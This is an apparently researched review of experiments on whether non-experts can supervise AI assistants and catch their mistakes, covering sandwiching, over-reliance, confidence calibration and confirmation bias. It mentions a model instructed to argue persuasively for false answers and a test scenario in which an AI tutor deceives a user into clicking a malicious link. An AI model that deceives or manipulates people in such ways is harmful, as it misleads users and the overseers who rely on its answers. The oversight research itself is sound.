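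Half the participants, on average, used the chatbot from the start. The others answered each question alone, then again with the chatbot, so the researchers could compare each person's two answers. The 396 questions covered mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios, which ask whether characters in short stories did something wrong. The researchers had removed questions with errors. They scored people and models on the same questions, which Bowman and colleagues had not done in 2022.

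The letter-only scores below are the few-shot ones:

| Accuracy (%) | People alone | With the model, straight away | With the model, after answering alone | Model, letter-only | Model, free-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 92 | 90 | 74 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, high-school mathematics | 41 | 70 | 73 | 49 | 85 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 52 | 52 | 44 | 73 |
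| GPT-4o, conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 84 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 72 |
| Llama, elementary mathematics | 81 | 86 | 90 | 43 | 88 |
| Llama, high-school mathematics | 45 | 62 | 64 | 30 | 64 |
| Llama, college mathematics | 40 | 46 | 48 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama, conceptual physics | 46 | 67 | 73 | 57 | 62 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 72 | 74 | 31 | 49 |

On high-school mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored higher than the model alone when it answered with only a letter, but lower than the model alone when it answered in free text. Both differences have p-values below 0.01, so more data would be unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The free-text score is closer to the help people had, because they could read GPT-4o's working in the chat, while the letter-only score measures how well it does without working.

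The choice of baseline matters much less in conceptual physics, probably because these questions need little calculation. GPT-4o alone scored 96% when it answered with only a letter and 97% when it answered in free text. People using it scored 84%, which was 29 points above their unaided accuracy but still well below the model alone on either measure.

Letting the model answer in free text doesn't always give the higher baseline. On moral scenarios, GPT-4o scored higher when it gave only a letter, and people using it scored between its two results. None of the differences between the model's scores and the assisted scores was large enough to rule out chance.

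The result for moral scenarios with Llama shows why beating the model isn't enough to show that its help worked. People using Llama beat its free-text score by at least 23 points, the largest such lead in the study. But people alone scored 79%, and people with Llama's help scored 72% to 74%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.32), so the help may have done no harm, but it didn't raise scores. People beat Llama because they were already much better than it at the task, which is the reverse of the sandwiching setup.

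These overall scores weight each subject by its number of questions. GPT-4o scored 71% letter-only and 87% free-text, while people using it scored about 78%, which is 7 points above the first score and 9 below the second. Llama scored 39% letter-only and 64% free-text, while people using it scored 69% if they went straight to it and 73% if they answered first. People using Llama therefore beat it on both measures, but most of their lead over its free-text score comes from moral scenarios. Their lead across the other four subjects together is between 1 and 4 points, and it isn't statistically significant in any one of them.

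People using Llama did 2 to 6 points better in every subject if they had tried the question themselves first. People using GPT-4o showed no such pattern. Trying a question first may make it easier to notice a weak model's mistakes, though each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance.

A study can reach a favourable verdict by comparing assisted people with people working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports "significant synergy" among 667 people using the same two models, because GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 points and Llama by 23. Vaccaro and colleagues would call this augmentation, since both gains are measured against people working alone. On high-school mathematics in ChatBench, assisted people scored about 30 points higher than they did alone, but 12 to 15 points below GPT-4o's free-text score.

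### Where people lost answers the model had

A person can end up below the free-text score by rejecting a correct answer or by never getting one. To find out which was more common, Chang and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text attempts and looked at the conversations that still ended in a wrong answer. A separate instance of GPT-4o read and classified them, so the percentages are approximate:

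| | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | more than 300 | 116 |
| The model gave the correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| The model gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| The model gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| The person's first real prompt differed from the original question | 69% | 58% |

In about two thirds of these conversations with GPT-4o and three quarters of those with Llama, the person never received the correct answer, usually because they had asked a related but different question. They had often left out necessary information. If someone asked about the marbles without mentioning that the first one stays out of the bag, the model might calculate the probability as if it goes back in. The result, 13/25, would be correct for that question but is not one of the options.

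Changing the question sometimes helped. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that the free-text model answered correctly less than 10% of the time but the person finished with the correct answer. The model had given that answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama. In about a tenth, it started with a wrong answer or none and reached the right one later, which is the kind of improvement the 2022 participants described. In the conversations where the model never gave the correct answer, people either knew better or guessed well among four options.

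People using GPT-4o scored below the model's own free-text accuracy on 57% of questions and above it on 15%. People using Llama scored below that model's accuracy on 39% of questions and above it on 44%.

A standard test assumes that the user asks the question as written, the model answers it and the user accepts the answer. Only 34% of conversations followed that pattern, so it is not surprising that even free-text scores predicted poorly which questions people would get right. The correlation was about 0.45. If assisted people had matched the model's accuracy on each question, it would have been around 0.9, even allowing for the small number of answers per question.

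### The effect of disabling copy and paste

The study's interface stopped participants from copying the question, so they had to retype or paraphrase it. Chang and colleagues wanted to keep people from pasting it into other tools, or from pasting it into the chatbot and doing nothing more. They also argue that someone with a real question usually has it in their head, with no text to copy. The free-text score is a proxy for the score participants would have got by pasting the question.

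This makes the comparison harder to interpret as a test of oversight. The free-text score measures how well a developer would do by sending the model the full question, with no people involved. But a human supervisor could send the full question too. Part of the shortfall in ChatBench therefore comes from the effort of typing out a long question with its options, and that part is little evidence of whether people can judge the reply. The 2022 participants could paste, which may be one reason they did better relative to their model.

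*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* gives some idea of how much of the shortfall remains when people do receive an answer. It reanalyses the ChatBench participants who had answered alone first, keeping only cases in which the model recommended a definite option. That left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time and GPT-4o alone 88.4%, a shortfall of about 3 points instead of 9, though still statistically significant (p = 0.002). People using Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, which is no clear difference. The models may be more likely to give a definite answer on easier questions, so the smaller shortfall can't all be attributed to better communication.

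The people in this subset still lost some points by rejecting good advice. When their first answer disagreed with GPT-4o's recommendation, they adopted the recommendation about 70% of the time. A simulated rule instead picked the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's stated confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on each question. It would have followed GPT-4o in about 92% of those cases and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points, almost to the level of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than people did. The rule didn't take the content of the replies into account, and people apparently found something useful in it when the model was weak.

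### Corrected and spoiled first answers

Participants who answered twice corrected 54% of their wrong first answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong. At those rates, a person who first got 60 of 100 questions right would correct about 22 answers and spoil 6. The net gain of about 16 points is close to the improvement in the study as a whole.

Both rates concern people's own answers, so they can't show whether people improved on the model. People probably made many of their corrections by copying the chatbot. Chang and colleagues checked 66 cases from their pilot studies in which someone switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63. People using GPT-4o would have scored 87% if they had accepted its free-text answer every time, well above their actual score.

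### How far the 2022 baselines meet the objection

The zero-shot and five-shot scores from 2022 are letter-only, so comparing people with those alone could have been as misleading as the letter-only comparison for high-school mathematics. Bowman and colleagues had already dealt with the most serious form of this problem, because they measured people's lead of about 10 points against the best-of-20 score, for which the model wrote out its reasoning.

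Writing out its reasoning raised the 2022 model's score by less than 4 points on MMLU and less than 8 on QuALITY. In ChatBench, moving from letter-only to free-text answers raised GPT-4o's score by 16 points and Llama's by 25. The choice of subjects probably explains much of the difference. More than half of the ChatBench questions are mathematics, where writing out the steps matters most, while MMLU as a whole tests a lot of factual knowledge. In conceptual physics, free text added only 1 point for GPT-4o and 5 for Llama. The 2022 model was also worse at reasoning, as its users noticed when they asked it to do arithmetic.

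The model could have done better by itself than it did with best-of-20. That method chose among the attempts by predicted human preference, which may have favoured well-written solutions that were wrong. The researchers could instead have taken the most common answer among the 20. They could also have automated some of the participants' methods, with a script that put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question or searched the story for any quotation the model gave. Bowman and colleagues themselves thought reasoning prompts could be improved.

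If a script like that had closed the 10-point gap, the participants' contribution would have been a good way of prompting that a developer could have used without them. A gain of that size is conceivable, because GPT-3.5 gained almost as much when it imitated one of Recchia and colleagues' participants, though partly by luck. A script would have more trouble deciding whether a genuine quotation was relevant, so people's judgment may have been harder to replace on QuALITY than on MMLU.

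The 2022 results also lack the simplest baseline, the accuracy of the model's ordinary reply to the full question. It would probably have been no higher than the best-of-20 score, which had 20 attempts to choose from, but it would show how well participants could have done by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. The transcripts contain part of this evidence, because wherever a participant started a conversation by pasting in a whole question, researchers could check whether the model's first reply was right and whether the participant improved on it.

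## Whether non-experts notice when the model is wrong

A participant who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will score 75%, but so can one who catches many of the model's mistakes and rejects some of its correct answers. To find out whether participants notice mistakes, researchers have to score the questions the model got wrong separately from those it got right.

This table shows how the second person might have answered 100 questions with two options each:

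| | Person accepts the model's answer | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (75 questions) | Help accepted: 65 | Help refused: 10 |
| Model wrong (25 questions) | Error accepted: 15 | Error caught: 10 |

The person gets 65 + 10 = 75 questions right. They accept 87% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and the 27-point difference measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference is zero for someone who always agrees, because they accept 100% of both. It is also zero for someone who rejects a fifth of the answers at random, but that person scores only 65%.

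The table doesn't show what people would have answered alone, which matters because accepting the model's error does harm only if the person would otherwise have been right. Jain and colleagues therefore define over-reliance as doing worse with help than without it on questions the model gets wrong. They measure under-reliance by how often people still answer wrongly when the model is right.

Recchia and colleagues group participants' belief shifts by whether the model was right, whereas ChatBench groups correction rates by whether the person's own first answer was right.

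### The leadership question

Bowman and colleagues published the conversation about Lewin, Lippitt and White's 1939 leadership experiment to show how the 2022 method could fail. The question was which form of leadership produced the most work, and the options were laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian (the correct answer), and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic.

The participant used the methods others had recommended, starting with a general question about the experiment. The assistant described preschool children playing with blocks in an autocratic or a democratic setting. It reported that the democratic group was more cooperative, took more initiative and was more satisfied, but gave no information about how much work either group did.

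In a new conversation, the participant asked whether it was true or false that laissez-faire leadership produced the most work. The assistant correctly answered that it was false and added that laissez-faire groups had done the least work, autocratic groups a moderate amount and democratic groups the most.

The participant then started a third conversation and asked the same true-or-false question about authoritarian leadership. The assistant made its decisive mistake by replying that this was false too. This time it replied that "participative" leadership had produced the most work and that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective. The participant chose democratic leadership as the answer.

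The assistant ranked laissez-faire leadership last in the second conversation and authoritarian leadership last in the third, so at least one ranking was wrong. In the third, it also placed participative leadership above democratic leadership, though the participant may have taken the two words to mean the same thing. But the question was about the most productive style, and the replies seemed consistent on that. Someone who noticed the contradiction would have had a reason to doubt the assistant, but no evidence that authoritarian leadership was the right answer.

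The participant never tested the democratic option. Doing so probably wouldn't have helped, because the assistant had already called democratic groups the most productive and would likely have replied "true".

Asking a model the same question again after a reset can catch only some of its errors. Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions. It always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong because of false beliefs, and guesses at random on the other 20. If someone asks each question once, the model will get about 80 right. If they ask each question three times, resetting the model in between, its answers will agree on the 80 questions it doesn't guess on and, by chance, on about 5 of the guesses. About 72.5 of those 85 consistent answers, or 85%, will be right.

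The check is useful in this example because it exposes most of the guesses. But all 10 false beliefs pass it, and the person now has more reason to trust them. The leadership conversation looks like a case of a false belief passing the check, but Bowman and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Learning from the correct answers

The participant learned of the mistake immediately because the 2022 interface showed the correct answer after each question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of feedback matters.

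Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. With some participants it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and with others it argued for the wrong answer in all four. The researchers used the fifth conversation to test how much influence the model still had.

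| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers learned whether their model was consistently right or consistently wrong. Those who did not see them followed the wrong model about as readily as the right one. The questions were hard, and a separate group of students had got only 47% of them right, so participants had little knowledge to help them judge the arguments. A model arguing for a true answer was more persuasive than one arguing for a false answer only when participants were already very confident in their own position.

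This makes the feedback in the 2022 experiment look more important. The comparison isn't exact, because Jones and colleagues instructed their model to defend false answers, and mistakes a model makes without such instructions may be easier or harder to catch.

### Raters checking factual claims

The leadership participant had no outside source, but participants in Jain and colleagues' October 2025 Google DeepMind study could search the web. Three trained raters had already judged the accuracy of each sentence from Gemini's replies, and the study used their majority view as the answer key.

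The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right about 60% of the time. The study's main chart gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but its statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the separate scores below better.

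The researchers recruited participants through Prolific without selecting for skill at fact-checking and divided them into ten groups averaging 72 people each. The table compares most of the groups that saw some of the fact-checker's output with the group that worked unaided. "No clear change" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
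|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, better | Worse |
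| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Participants relied too much on the fact-checker when its verdict came with supporting reasoning and quotations or with a confidence score, despite warnings throughout the interface that the information might be misleading. Every group also relied on it too little at times, since nobody reached 100% on the sentences it judged correctly. This under-reliance was greatest among people who saw only search results or two opposing outputs. They did about as well as unaided participants whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the help.

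People who saw the fact-checker's quotations, reasoning and verdict scored 69.8% overall, only 2.5 points above the 67.3% unaided score. They were 86% accurate on sentences with a correct verdict, which implies that they were only about 45% accurate when the verdict was wrong. The fact-checker therefore raised accuracy by about 15 points when its verdict was correct and lowered it by about 16 points when it was wrong, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

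A more accurate fact-checker would have made this harder to see. If its verdicts had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, their average accuracy would have risen by about 12 points, but they would still have been worse than people working alone at judging the claims it got wrong.

Paying people extra for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The researchers offered further groups a bonus equal to the hourly rate for getting at least 80% right. On the sentences that the fact-checker misjudged, unaided participants got 67.1% right with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. But people who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus.

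Practice made the full output less useful. In a later round, when many participants had more experience, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose to 74.1%. People who saw the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score did significantly worse, at 70.0%. Even with more experience, participants were less accurate when they saw the verdict.

Over-reliance was easy to detect on these sentences because people would have answered many of them correctly without the model. In a true sandwiching experiment, they would answer fewer correctly on their own, so over-reliance would be harder to detect.

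### Two suggested answers or smaller tasks

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a May 2026 study of a wider range of questions. These cover general knowledge, fact-finding, logic puzzles, long texts and conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and recruited participants from a Prolific pool of people with experience evaluating AI models.

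Researchers tested two forms of help on questions where the model had low confidence. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the model split the question into smaller tasks and answered them. Participants supplied answers for the tasks where its confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

The final comparison used 122 questions, of which the model alone got 46 right and 76 wrong:

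| Accuracy | Unaided | With two suggested answers | With the question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

People could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, but they still accepted most of its mistakes. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Its suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when it was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.21).

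The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition in the DeepMind study, because on average people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had done unaided. The suggestions helped less on those questions than on the ones the model got right, but the published intervals imply that the 12-point difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

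The result is still discouraging for oversight. The model alone scored 37.7%. Seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy by almost 10 points, but only to about the same level as the model's. They gained mainly by adopting its right answers, and corrected too few of its wrong ones to clearly outperform it.

The researchers also examined individual questions to see when suggestions misled people. On 18 questions, both suggestions were wrong but most people still found the right answer. Often one suggestion was close to correct and easy to fix. On 15 others, most unaided people were right but most people with suggestions were wrong. Eight of these were factual questions that people could have looked up. The researchers suspect that people used a suggestion as a shortcut when checking it would have been tedious. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was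 right.

Splitting up the question did not produce the same asymmetry. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points when the model was right and rose by 1.2 points when it was wrong, and each change could be due to chance. This may mean people defer less when they don't see a suggested answer to the whole question. But they did see the model's proposed answers to the smaller tasks, and the model wrote the final answer, so the scores are weak evidence of whether anyone noticed a mistake.

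The method also sometimes produced tasks that did not address the original question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get someone to click on a malicious link. Participants were supposed to judge whether its behaviour was suspicious, but the model split the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, none of them about the tutor's behaviour. Every final answer about deception was wrong, although unaided people had often been right.

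### Law students reviewing court cases

People were much better at catching mistakes in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, published in July 2026. The cases came from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy unpaid debts had sued the debtors. Before granting a default judgment, the court has to check that the company's documents meet certain requirements. For example, the complaint must give the date of the last payment, a sworn declaration must support it, and the company must have sued within four years of that date.

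The case files averaged about 55 pages. The AI assistant found passages relevant to each requirement, and a program searched for them in the original documents and discarded any it couldn't find. The assistant then recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short explanation that cited the remaining passages. A reviewer could open the original page and see the cited passage highlighted.

The assistant's citations made several kinds of error easy to see. The assistant could not cite an invented quotation, and a reviewer could quickly notice that a cited date came from the wrong document or did not refer to a payment. Reviewers also had a checklist that divided the requirements into narrow questions, which gave them a clear standard for judging each passage. A missed page would be harder to notice, because the reviewer would have to search for evidence the assistant had not cited.

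The 66 reviewers were law students who knew legal terms and how to read a case file but were new to this kind of review. They received printed reference material and 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in such reviews. They had ten minutes per case, while court staff took about four on average. Though not experts, they were far better prepared than someone answering an unfamiliar exam question. Other law students, trained by a lawyer, had set the answer key by three-person majority vote.

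Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than those without it and took about a quarter less time. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether reviewers found defects, because defects were rare. The published figures imply that the documents failed to meet the requirement in 89 of the 1,428 judgments each group made. Someone who marked every requirement as satisfied would have scored about 94%, the same as reviewers with the assistant.

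Counting the two kinds of error separately gives a better picture. These approximate counts follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall figures:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 144 | 76 |

Reviewers with the assistant found more defects and made about half as many false rejections as unaided reviewers. They also corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. But unaided reviewers did slightly better on the requirements where the assistant was wrong, so its recommendations still misled some people. The researchers describe this as a general trend, though the differences were small.

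The assistant was also only modestly more accurate than unaided reviewers, who were right on 78% to 97% of judgments, depending on the requirement. Its lead ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points. Reviewers who can nearly do the task alone have a good chance of recognising a mistake when they see the relevant page. The experiment can't show how much of their success came from the citations and how much from their training, because everyone with the assistant saw both its recommendations and the citations.

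### When a citation appears to support a wrong answer

Doctors were much worse at resisting an AI assistant's mistakes when the evidence seemed to support the wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology first answered medical questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. They also rated whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, whether or not they believed it.

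Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| Assistant's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Doctors adopted the assistant's correct answer in 64% of the cases where they had first been wrong. They kept their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where the assistant was wrong. When both were wrong, no doctor found the right answer. The assistant was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the doctors would have scored about 5 points higher if they had always agreed with it.

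Whether doctors resisted the assistant's wrong answers depended heavily on the citations. Those who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random, so some doctors may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

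The results may differ from the court study's because a citation can prove less about a diagnosis than about what a court filing says. A reader can confirm that a filing states a payment date by reading the cited sentence. A passage from a medical textbook can be genuine and relevant to a disease, but someone still has to decide whether the patient has that disease, and even a specialist who checks the passage carefully can get this wrong.

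## Whether confidence warns of error

People who can't correct a wrong answer may still sense that it is doubtful. A developer could then send doubtful answers to an expert or leave them out of the training data. This works only if people are less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Confidence and accuracy in 2022

The instructions for the 2022 experiment asked participants to take their confidence ratings seriously and warned that a confident wrong answer was much worse than an uncertain one. Bowman and colleagues found that people were far more confident when they could use the model:

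| | MMLU, unaided | MMLU, with the model | QuALITY, unaided | QuALITY, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 75.4% | 48.6% | 76.8% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | −3 | +5 | −11 | −2 |
| Calibration error (points) | 6 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

With assistance, confidence rose 8 or 9 points more than accuracy on both tasks. On MMLU, this turned slight underconfidence into slight overconfidence. People working alone on QuALITY had been much more underconfident, so the extra rise brought their confidence close to their accuracy. The 5-point overconfidence on MMLU is only one to two standard errors of the assisted score, so it could be due to chance.

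Calibration error doubled on MMLU and fell by more than half on QuALITY. These figures are less precise than they look, because Bowman and colleagues gave each of the five confidence levels equal weight, however many answers it contained. Suppose participants chose the lowest level, 25%, for only 10 of their 400 assisted answers and got 5 right by luck. The 25-point gap at that level would reflect underconfidence, yet it would add 5 points to the overall calibration error, almost as much as the whole increase on MMLU.

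Seeing the correct answer after each question probably helped participants judge their own accuracy.

Other research is also mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which AI tools reduced overconfidence but sometimes made people judge their own performance less precisely.

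Well-calibrated confidence ratings don't necessarily help identify errors. Someone who is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but their ratings don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. To find the errors, a developer needs ratings that are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### What 99% confidence meant

In Bowman and colleagues' study, the combined vote of four assisted participants reached 99% confidence, the maximum possible, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions. The vote was right on 81% of those MMLU questions and 88% of those QuALITY questions.

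About 16 of the 84 MMLU answers were wrong. If 99% confidence had been justified, about one would have been. But the 99% comes from the voting formula, which multiplies the four people's probabilities, so it doesn't show that any individual was that confident.

Suppose all four choose B with 60% confidence, which leaves about 13.3% for each of the other options. The product for B is 0.6⁴, or 0.1296. For each of the others it is 0.133⁴, or about 0.0003. Rescaling the four products so that they add up to 100% gives B a combined confidence of 99.3%, although nobody was more than 60% sure. The same calculation gives these results for other votes:

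| Four participants' answers | Combined confidence in B |
|---|---|
| All choose B at 60% | 99.3% |
| All choose B at 80% | above 99.9% |
| Three choose B at 80%, one chooses C at 80% | 99.2% |
| Two choose B at 80%, two are guessing at 25% | 98.0% |

Assisted participants on MMLU stated 80% confidence on average, so three who agreed could push the vote past 99% even if the fourth disagreed.

Multiplying is reasonable if the four people have independent evidence, because four separate reasons to believe B are much stronger than one. But these participants all consulted the same model. If its output gave each of them the same false claim, and each became 60% sure of B for that reason alone, the group would have only one piece of evidence. Its confidence should stay at 60%, but the formula would raise it to 99.3%.

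The 81% and 88% figures therefore show mainly that participants made the same errors, which the formula treated as independent. Some individuals were also confidently wrong, as on the question about leadership styles, but these figures don't measure how often that happened.

The combined ratings were not much use as a warning either. The MMLU vote was right on 78 questions in all, so it must have been right on about 10 of the 16 that fell short of 99%, or 63%. That is lower than the 81% accuracy on the high-confidence answers, but about 16 of the 22 errors on MMLU and 11 of the 14 on QuALITY were in the high-confidence group. A developer who kept only the 99% answers on MMLU would have discarded 16 questions to raise accuracy from 78% to 81%.

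### Twenty minutes of web research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people use the web and gave them enough time to do so. They used Upwork to recruit 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task reliably. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, with 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that people could not find them by searching for their text.

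GPT-4 had written a reasoned answer to every question in advance, and 75% of its answers were right. Participants could read each answer but not talk to the model, and all they knew about its accuracy was that it was right most of the time. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without AI chatbots, and recorded their screens. They gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research.

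Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each labelled by priority. In one case, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 made its choice because one option used the word for crying and the other used the word for screaming. Its high-priority questions were about the exact meanings of those two words.

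The research questions did not improve accuracy:

| | With research questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

Neither group as a whole beat 75%, the score participants would have gotten by copying GPT-4 every time. Given the overall result, the research questions probably did not help by more than a point or two.

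In the first wave, people with the research questions did slightly worse than those without them. That disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The bonus may have led everyone to research more carefully, but the comparison of the two waves was exploratory and the second wave was small.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, and Recchia and colleagues note that it also happened in the second wave, when people were paid for correct answers.

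Confidence did help somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Participants' belief in GPT-4's answer rose by 0.72 more in log-odds between the start and end of a question when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Someone who went from 50% to 70% confidence in a wrong answer would have reached about 83% in a right one. A developer could use that difference to rank answers by how doubtful they were, but could not treat high confidence after research as a sign that someone had successfully checked the answer.

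The research questions made people's confidence a slightly weaker sign of whether GPT-4 was right. People who had the questions became as confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as everyone else did, but gained less confidence in its right ones.

### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. In their account, reading GPT-4's answer led people to expect it to be right. They then gained confidence whenever they found support for any of its claims, and often took a failure to find contradictions as further support. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing specifically disputed it.

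Finding no contradiction is a good reason to be somewhat more confident in an answer. Suppose GPT-4 gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so someone who finds nothing wrong with an answer should raise their confidence in it from 75% to 83%.

But their average confidence in the wrong answers should fall. It would drop to zero for the 10 they caught and rise to 83% for the 15 they missed, for an average of 50%. If their research could never expose an error, their confidence should stay at 75%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests people gave too much weight to weak support or overlooked evidence against the answer.

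A less troubling possibility is that people at first trusted GPT-4 less than its record justified, then came to trust it more as they saw that many of its claims were true. Their confidence would then rise for both right and wrong answers. To isolate confirmation bias, researchers could show different people opposite answers to the same question and check whether each group found support for the answer it had read.

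The quality of the research questions may also explain the lack of improvement. The researchers asked subject experts to review the six research questions for each of the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong. The experts judged that only 39% of these questions would probably lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the average was 55%. The share was lowest for Lojban, at 4 out of 18, and highest for surgery, at 10 out of 18. Every problem had at least one useful research question, but participants had no way to know which questions were useful.

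Poor guidance is a good explanation for why the research questions failed to help, but it can't explain why people who never saw those questions also became more confident in wrong answers. The difficulty of the subjects may have contributed in both groups, since a non-expert can read a relevant page about surgery or evidence law without realising that it contradicts the answer. Few people in the second wave spent more than 20 minutes on a question, although the instructions allowed it.

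Confirmation bias could affect supervisors even if nobody shows them the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone evaluating a powerful model may be able to guess its answer, and may already expect it to be right. Replacing people with AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that an AI judge's prior beliefs have more influence when no single test can settle the question, because the judge can stop searching after finding weak support.

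### The ten people who worked without GPT-4

Ten further people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the two main groups, but their scores were much more spread out:

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Web research only | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, research questions and web research | 73% | 6 points |

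Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than almost all of the 106. GPT-4's answers may therefore have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores, bringing both closer to its own accuracy of 75%. People who accepted most of its answers would end up with similar scores.

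The evidence for this is weak. The researchers added this group later and did not assign people to it at random, so its members may have differed from the others in ability or effort. With only ten people, the standard error of the group's average accuracy is almost 4 points, so GPT-4's answers could have raised or lowered accuracy by several points without this comparison showing it.

With web access, people working without the model did about as well on average as the model, which also suggests that the questions no longer fitted the sandwiching design well.

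The researchers tried to turn the two best performers' methods into a better way of prompting a model. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of those performers' research and had it write similar records for new questions. GPT-4o did no better with these imagined searches than when asked the questions directly.

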